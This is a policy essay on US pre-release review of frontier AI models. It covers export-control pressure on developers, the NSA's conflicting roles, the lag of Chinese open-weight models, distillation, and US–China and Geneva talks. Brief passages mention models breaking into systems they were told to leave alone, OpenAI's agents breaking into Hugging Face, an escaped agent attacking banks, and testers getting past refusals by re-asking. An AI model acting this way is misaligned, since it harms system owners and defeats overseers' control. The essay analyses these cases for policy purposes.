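In late July, when the framework was almost finished, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether it was truly voluntary among the open questions. The best reason for doubt came in October from Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and now sits on the Super Intelligence Force. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that he promised to use executive tools, including export controls, on companies that do not cooperate with the government.

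Michael might have been thinking of a company that ignores a security breach, and did not necessarily mean that every developer must submit its models for review. But a developer deciding whether to refuse a review would have to guess what he meant, and he has an obvious interest in leaving it vague.

| Possible loss | How officials could impose it | Evidence of pressure | What the evidence lacks |
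|---|---|---|---|
| Government contracts | Ending them, or a supply-chain designation | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic after it refused contract terms | That dispute was about military use, not review |
| Permission to serve foreigners | An is-informed letter | The June order and Michael's promise | Anthropic had let the government test its safeguards |
| Goodwill | Slower approvals, fewer permitted partners, public criticism | Lutnick kept the power to change the Mythos list, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 when asked | No public record of a threat to OpenAI |

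Export permission is probably the most important of these powers for a big developer. A company can survive without Pentagon contracts, but Fable 5 had customers all over the world. Anthropic, valued at more than $900 billion, was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so a long closure would have come at a terrible time. It negotiated and left the lawsuit to a customer, which was sensible given how slowly its supply-chain cases were moving.

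Even a small chance of an export order can make a voluntary review hard to refuse. Suppose a review would delay a launch by ten days, an order would shut the model down for 60, and the model earns the same amount every day. Refusing saves ten days of revenue but risks losing 60, so it makes financial sense only if the chance of an order is below one in six. If Sacks is right that a developer can fit the review around its other preparations, refusing saves no revenue, and even a slight risk of an order is a reason to agree.

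The terms on which Anthropic got its models back are further evidence of pressure. The company accepted them while its main product was offline, so it did not volunteer in the ordinary sense. According to The Next Web, the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to provide computing power for the testers' research and staff to work beside them, and to join the clearinghouse for software flaws.

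Anthropic might have agreed to most of them anyway. It had worked with government testers for nearly two years and wanted Congress to make review compulsory. US officials had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the government still acted against the model three days afterward. Developers have less to gain from review if it doesn't protect them from a surprise order. Officials could change this by promising in writing not to restrict a reviewed model unless they have new evidence, and to share that evidence before acting.

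A developer can still refuse review, and a small one with few foreign users and no federal contracts might do so safely. For the few companies whose models are likely to be covered, review looks voluntary mainly in the legal sense.

### When the reviewer is also a customer

The government's other powers are more troubling because the officials who hold them have a stake in the models. The Pentagon buys models, the NSA uses them for spying, and both help decide what happens before release.

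Officials could use review to delay a supplier they dislike. If reviewers cleared one company's model in ten days and held its competitor's for the full 30, the first company would gain almost three weeks of sales. Hegseth did not ease this concern when he celebrated the June order as more proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

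Some evidence points the other way. Lutnick signed the order, not Hegseth, and the request to OpenAI came two weeks later. Government agencies that used Mythos 5 for defence also lost it, along with everyone else. An administration that only wanted to reward its favourite suppliers would probably have chosen a method that did the government less harm.

Officials might also be too lenient with a model they need. For example, a military command might spend a year building a planning system around one developer's models, and a reviewer might then find that the newest version sometimes breaks into systems it was told to leave alone. A frank report could delay the project, which the reviewer's boss may run or want to run. No public evidence shows that this kind of leniency has occurred, but it would leave few traces.

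The compulsory review bill that Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced in November would sharpen this conflict. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to their models and would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. The bill would end the argument about whether review is voluntary, but it would also give an agency that wants the models for its own operations a strong say over who else can have them.

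If the NSA reviews a model by testing it on real software and the model finds an unknown flaw, the agency could keep the flaw secret and use it in an operation abroad. A developer that handed over its model to make the public safer would then have helped the NSA attack foreign systems, while its own customers remained exposed to the flaw.

### How other fields keep the roles apart

American officials already use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide what to do with software flaws that are not publicly known. An agency that finds one submits it to a board with members from civilian departments as well as the military and intelligence agencies. The board weighs the benefit of using the flaw against the harm of leaving it unpatched. Under the charter, which the White House published in 2017, the board starts from the view that disclosure is usually in the national interest.

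The process should cover most flaws found during a model review, but it has weaknesses. The NSA provides the secretariat, the board's decisions are mostly secret, and agreements with outside partners can keep some flaws out of the process. An agreement between the NSA and a developer could conceivably do this by accident if it made all test findings confidential.

Private researchers often use a simpler rule. Google's Project Zero gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the details, so the flaw can't be kept secret indefinitely. Disclosure rules can also go wrong. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within 48 hours, and foreign security researchers suspect that its intelligence services use those flaws before anyone else has a fix.

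In other industries, Congress has assigned conflicting roles to separate agencies. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until a 1974 law split it up and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but does not write the aviation rules, so it can criticise the agency that does. In 1983, Congress also created a testing director inside the Pentagon who reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary of Defense and does not work for the officials who buy the weapons.

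These arrangements are less secure than they look. Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025, and a reviewer of AI models would face the same risk if it displeased a president. Moving all the work to the Commerce Department would not remove the conflict either, because that department both promotes American technology abroad and restricts its export.

Separation also means less expertise, since few people outside the NSA know as much about attacks on well-defended networks. Britain's arrangement suggests that this problem is manageable. UK AISI belongs to the science and technology ministry, and for Zero Energy the National Cyber Security Centre contributed its knowledge but did not run the test.

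The United States could get part of the benefit without a new agency. Each access agreement could limit the NSA to testing the model under review, and require it to report any software flaw it finds to the software's maker within a fixed number of days unless the equities board objects. Someone outside the NSA would have to check the logs. A developer could ask for these terms now, and the NSA's answer would show how much bargaining power a developer has when it volunteers for review.

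## What one country's review can achieve when models exist abroad

An American review can delay an American model, but a developer in Beijing can still publish a similar one a few months later. Opponents conclude that review mostly holds back domestic companies while others catch up. They are right that its effect is temporary, since the leading Chinese open-weight models trail the best closed models by roughly four to seven months. Defenders could do a lot in those months, but the June order doesn't give most of them any extra time.

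### How far behind the open models are

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the earliest closed model that did as well as a given open one. *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Both figures are based on an index that combines many tests of general ability.

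UK AISI tested the hacking ability of two Chinese models in the summer of 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and a model almost seven months older on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the long attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months before it and wasn't the best model of its time. The headline range of four to seven months therefore understates V4-Pro's lag. In 2025 UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

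The newest estimate of the lag is a little longer: in October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The tests were different, so this doesn't prove that the gap has widened. But UK AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it well behind the leading American models at writing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. UK AISI had warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and they don't seem to have repeated it quickly.

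If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open model will match GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 model, between January and April 2027. That fits the NCSC's forecast of 2027.

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. One possible reason is that developers can train on material resembling a public test. An open model can also be clearly weaker than the best closed one even when the lag is short. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached only 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

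Safeguards on the open models barely hindered UK AISI's testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again. The model is also cheap to run. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

Washington can't require a Chinese developer to submit its model for review, but US government testers can download an open-weight model and test it themselves. The Commerce Department's centre, then called CAISI, did this with GLM-5.2. It judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Such tests help defenders estimate how long they have before openly available models match the closed ones.

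### What thirty days adds to the head start

The lag gives defenders time to use the best closed models before attackers have an equally capable model without safeguards. Review can lengthen this time only for people who have the model during the review. Under the June order, those people are government testers, not hospitals or software companies.

The effect on trusted partners depends on how foreign developers make progress. If those developers learn mostly from the American model after its release, a 30-day delay also sets them back 30 days, and the partners keep the same head start. If they progress independently, the delay shortens that head start by 30 days. The table shows both cases, assuming for simplicity that partners and the public get the model on the same day and that the review delays release by the full 30 days.

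| Lag | Source of the estimate | Partners' head start without review | With review, if rivals learn from the release | With review, if rivals progress independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Epoch AI, overall; UK AISI, low end for cyber | 122 days | 122 days | 92 days |
| 6 months | Epoch AI, low end for cyber | 183 days | 183 days | 153 days |
| 7 months | High end of both cyber estimates | 213 days | 213 days | 183 days |

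Government agencies have 30 days more than the partners in every row, which helps if the agencies use the time to repair federal networks. The partners gain nothing from the review, and at the shortest lag they could lose a quarter of their head start. They would lose none of it if the review fits alongside the developer's own final checks, as David Sacks expects.

A longer gap between the partner release and the public release would help partners more. In the hypothetical case of Heron, partners had access 62 days before the public. If foreign developers learn from the public version, those 62 days add to their 122-day lag, giving partners a head start of 184 days.

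Review can also protect people from criminals who use the American model, because testers may persuade its developer to improve the safeguards. That benefit doesn't depend on what China does, at least until someone releases an open model of the same quality.

Defenders can also easily waste the head start that a better model gives them. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. The fixes were already public, so GLM-5.3 didn't have to find the flaws. A defender who finds a flaw with the best closed model and publishes the fix too early may therefore be helping an attacker who has a much weaker model.

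The cost of a delay to the developer depends on what it would have earned in that time. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion. A company of that size takes in about $178 million a day. If a new model would raise its revenue by 10 percent, a 30-day delay would cost it roughly $530 million in sales. This estimate is probably too high, because many customers will wait or keep paying for the old model. But a developer with a four-month lead over free competitors would also lose a quarter of that lead if the competitors aren't waiting for its release.

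The objection that review only delays domestic developers is strong if the review adds 30 days to their schedules, but weak if it runs during work they would be doing anyway.

### Distillation and theft

Distillation trains a new model (the student) on the answers that a stronger model (the teacher) gives to a large number of questions. For each question x and recorded answer y, training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the student gives to that answer. Answers that include the working are especially useful because they show how to reach a result.

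Training one model on another's answers can be very cheap. In 2023 researchers at Stanford spent about $600 teaching Meta's Llama model to follow instructions, using answers from an OpenAI model. That excludes the cost of training Llama itself, which Elbaum puts at $82,000.

Chinese companies probably distil American models on a large scale. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to send millions of requests. Such use is hard to spot. If five million requests were spread evenly over 5,000 accounts, each account would send 1,000, which a busy programmer could send in a month. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has called developers' interfaces for outside software an "unprotected pipeline" for American intellectual property.

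It is less clear how much distillation narrows the gap. Elbaum thinks Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for the trial and error that new abilities require, because the United States controls about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI computing and China about 15 percent. He infers that distillation probably explains a significant part of their progress, but concedes that its share is hard to measure. Strong researchers, published methods and rented computers abroad could also explain some of that progress. Comparing how fast Chinese models improved before and after an American developer cut off bulk use of its models would provide better evidence.

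The Decoder suggests in its headline that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because American developers block many hacking requests, so a model trained on their models' answers would have few good examples to learn from. It would also fit Epoch AI's estimates of the lag, which are four months overall and six to seven for cyber. If the explanation is right, a review that improves safeguards on public models would slow the spread of hacking ability abroad.

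Some people think protecting models matters more than reviewing releases. The argument is simple for weights, because anyone who stole them would have Astra today instead of a similar model next spring. Stopping distillation could also help. If it lengthened the lag before similar models appear from four months to six, defenders would gain about 60 days with each new model, whereas the review gives most defenders no extra time.

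That makes protection the better way to stay ahead of China. It doesn't stop a criminal in Ohio from misusing a public model, or a model from attacking systems it was told to leave alone, so it can't replace review.

### What the Chinese military is known to use

The public evidence on China's armed forces and language models is thin, and the best of it dates from 2024 and 2025. In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper by Chinese researchers, some at the army's Academy of Military Science, who had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama. They intended it for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce them once the researchers had the weights.

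By 2025 the interest had moved to Chinese models. Reuters found about a dozen procurement notices from the People's Liberation Army that year mentioning DeepSeek, and one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. It also reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University said a system using DeepSeek could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. That comparison doesn't show whether the system's assessments were any good.

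Procurement notices and papers show what officers want and what researchers have tried, but not that any combat unit relies on a model. Secret projects could be more advanced. In an interview for VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said he thinks the Chinese military wants AI mainly to make decisions faster than its opponents.

An American review would have changed little in these cases. Llama was already public, and DeepSeek is Chinese. Washington has more influence over chips and over bulk access to closed models than over what the Chinese military does with files it already has.

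### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain separates model testing from its rules for military use of AI. UK AISI, part of the science ministry, tests models by agreement with their developers and has no power to block a release. The Ministry of Defence has had ethical principles for military AI since 2022. In November 2024 it added JSP 936, a directive that explains how project teams should apply the principles and requires them to assign responsibility for each system. The directive governs which systems British forces may use and does not restrict what companies publish.

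UK AISI isn't fully separate from the military, because it works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. Still, a developer that gives UK AISI a model for testing isn't giving it to a military buyer or a spy agency, unlike one that gives a model to the NSA.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over releases. Its AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A targeting tool made only for the German army is outside the act, but the general-purpose model it is built on is still covered if the developer also sells that model to the public. Wherever they are based, developers of models with "systemic risk" must test the models, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. They don't need permission to release a model, but since August 2026 the European Commission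 has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

These duties also apply to open-weight models, which the White House has left out of its framework. In practice, though, the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations can exclude them. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters active at any one time, multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. For DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024, that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, but only after someone notices that it is dangerous. Withdrawing a model also works poorly once people have downloaded it.

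Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The tests concentrate on political and other banned content, whereas the British and American testers found that Kimi K3 helped with exploits and offensive cyber operations without refusing. The rules also don't cover services that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. Beijing could probably use this system to stop dangerous open-weight releases, since the companies and officials already deal with each other. China has published general principles about human control for its own armed forces, but no rules as detailed as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

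### What allies can count on

American review helps protect allies because fewer dangerous abilities reach the criminals who attack them. But allies' access to the best models depends on decisions in Washington. The June export order against Anthropic made no exception for allies, so a British hospital that had built its defences around Fable 5 would have had to replace it over a weekend.

Open-weight models are an obvious safeguard against losing access to closed ones. UK AISI points out that customers can run them privately and that the supplier can't change or discontinue a copy they already have. They can also be good enough for cyber defence. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help protect itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety,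 it didn’t*. Each time Washington cuts off access to a closed model, it gives friendly governments another reason to depend on Chinese open-weight models.

It is also unclear whether the framework makes foreign testers wait until the American review ends, the question Conner raised. If it does, UK AISI, which has some of the best testers in the world, would get Heron on 31 March at the earliest. If the developer released it the next day, the British tests would come too late to affect the release.

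The framework doesn't seem to prohibit all sharing, because UK AISI has since published results for GPT-6 Astra with the model's safeguards switched off. It could hardly have done so without OpenAI's help, though the results don't show when UK AISI first got the model. Adding a sentence to the framework that allows named allied testers to work at the same time as the Americans would solve the problem and give both governments a second opinion.

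### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to regular talks on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost the same except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare methods of "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency.

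That exchange is the part of the dialogue most likely to affect model releases. If Chinese officials began testing for hacking ability before Z.ai or Moonshot AI published a model, they would cover models that American review can't reach. Nobody has announced such a commitment. The incident channel would matter after something had gone wrong, for example if an escaped AI agent in one country started attacking the other's banks and the attack looked like a military operation.

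Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first part is much broader than the second, since it would cover even a drone choosing one lorry as a target, while "major military actions" might mean only the start of a war.

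VOA reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) cites China's state news agency as saying that Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", but the quoted passage does not mention the military. By comparison, the White House's published account of President Biden's 2024 meeting with Xi included their narrower agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

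If both governments keep to the November understanding, it will limit what their armed forces do, but it won't delay any model's release. Trump's position on releases is unclear. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". At the summit, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

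### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons are also about military conduct. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member countries that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that some autonomous weapons don't use AI at all. The law of armed conflict already applies to autonomous weapons, and a new protocol would add specific bans and limits.

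Campaigners had hoped for negotiations this year. A group of government experts had agreed on elements that a legal instrument could contain, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to turn them into a protocol. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' own count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, suggests that most members agreed with the campaigners.

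The review conference ended on 21 November with much less. Countries agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, without promising that it would be binding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so one country can block what the other 127 want. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blame the United States. In September, Le Poidevin (2026) had reported opposition from both countries in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*.

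American opposition is a little at odds with what Bessent said Trump had agreed with Xi a day before the conference was due to end. The positions are compatible if the administration wants informal understandings between great powers and no binding rules, but other countries cannot check an unwritten understanding.

A protocol, even a strong one, would restrict an army that builds a language model into a drone but would not restrict the company that released the model. Countries that want binding rules could negotiate outside the convention, as countries did for landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty.
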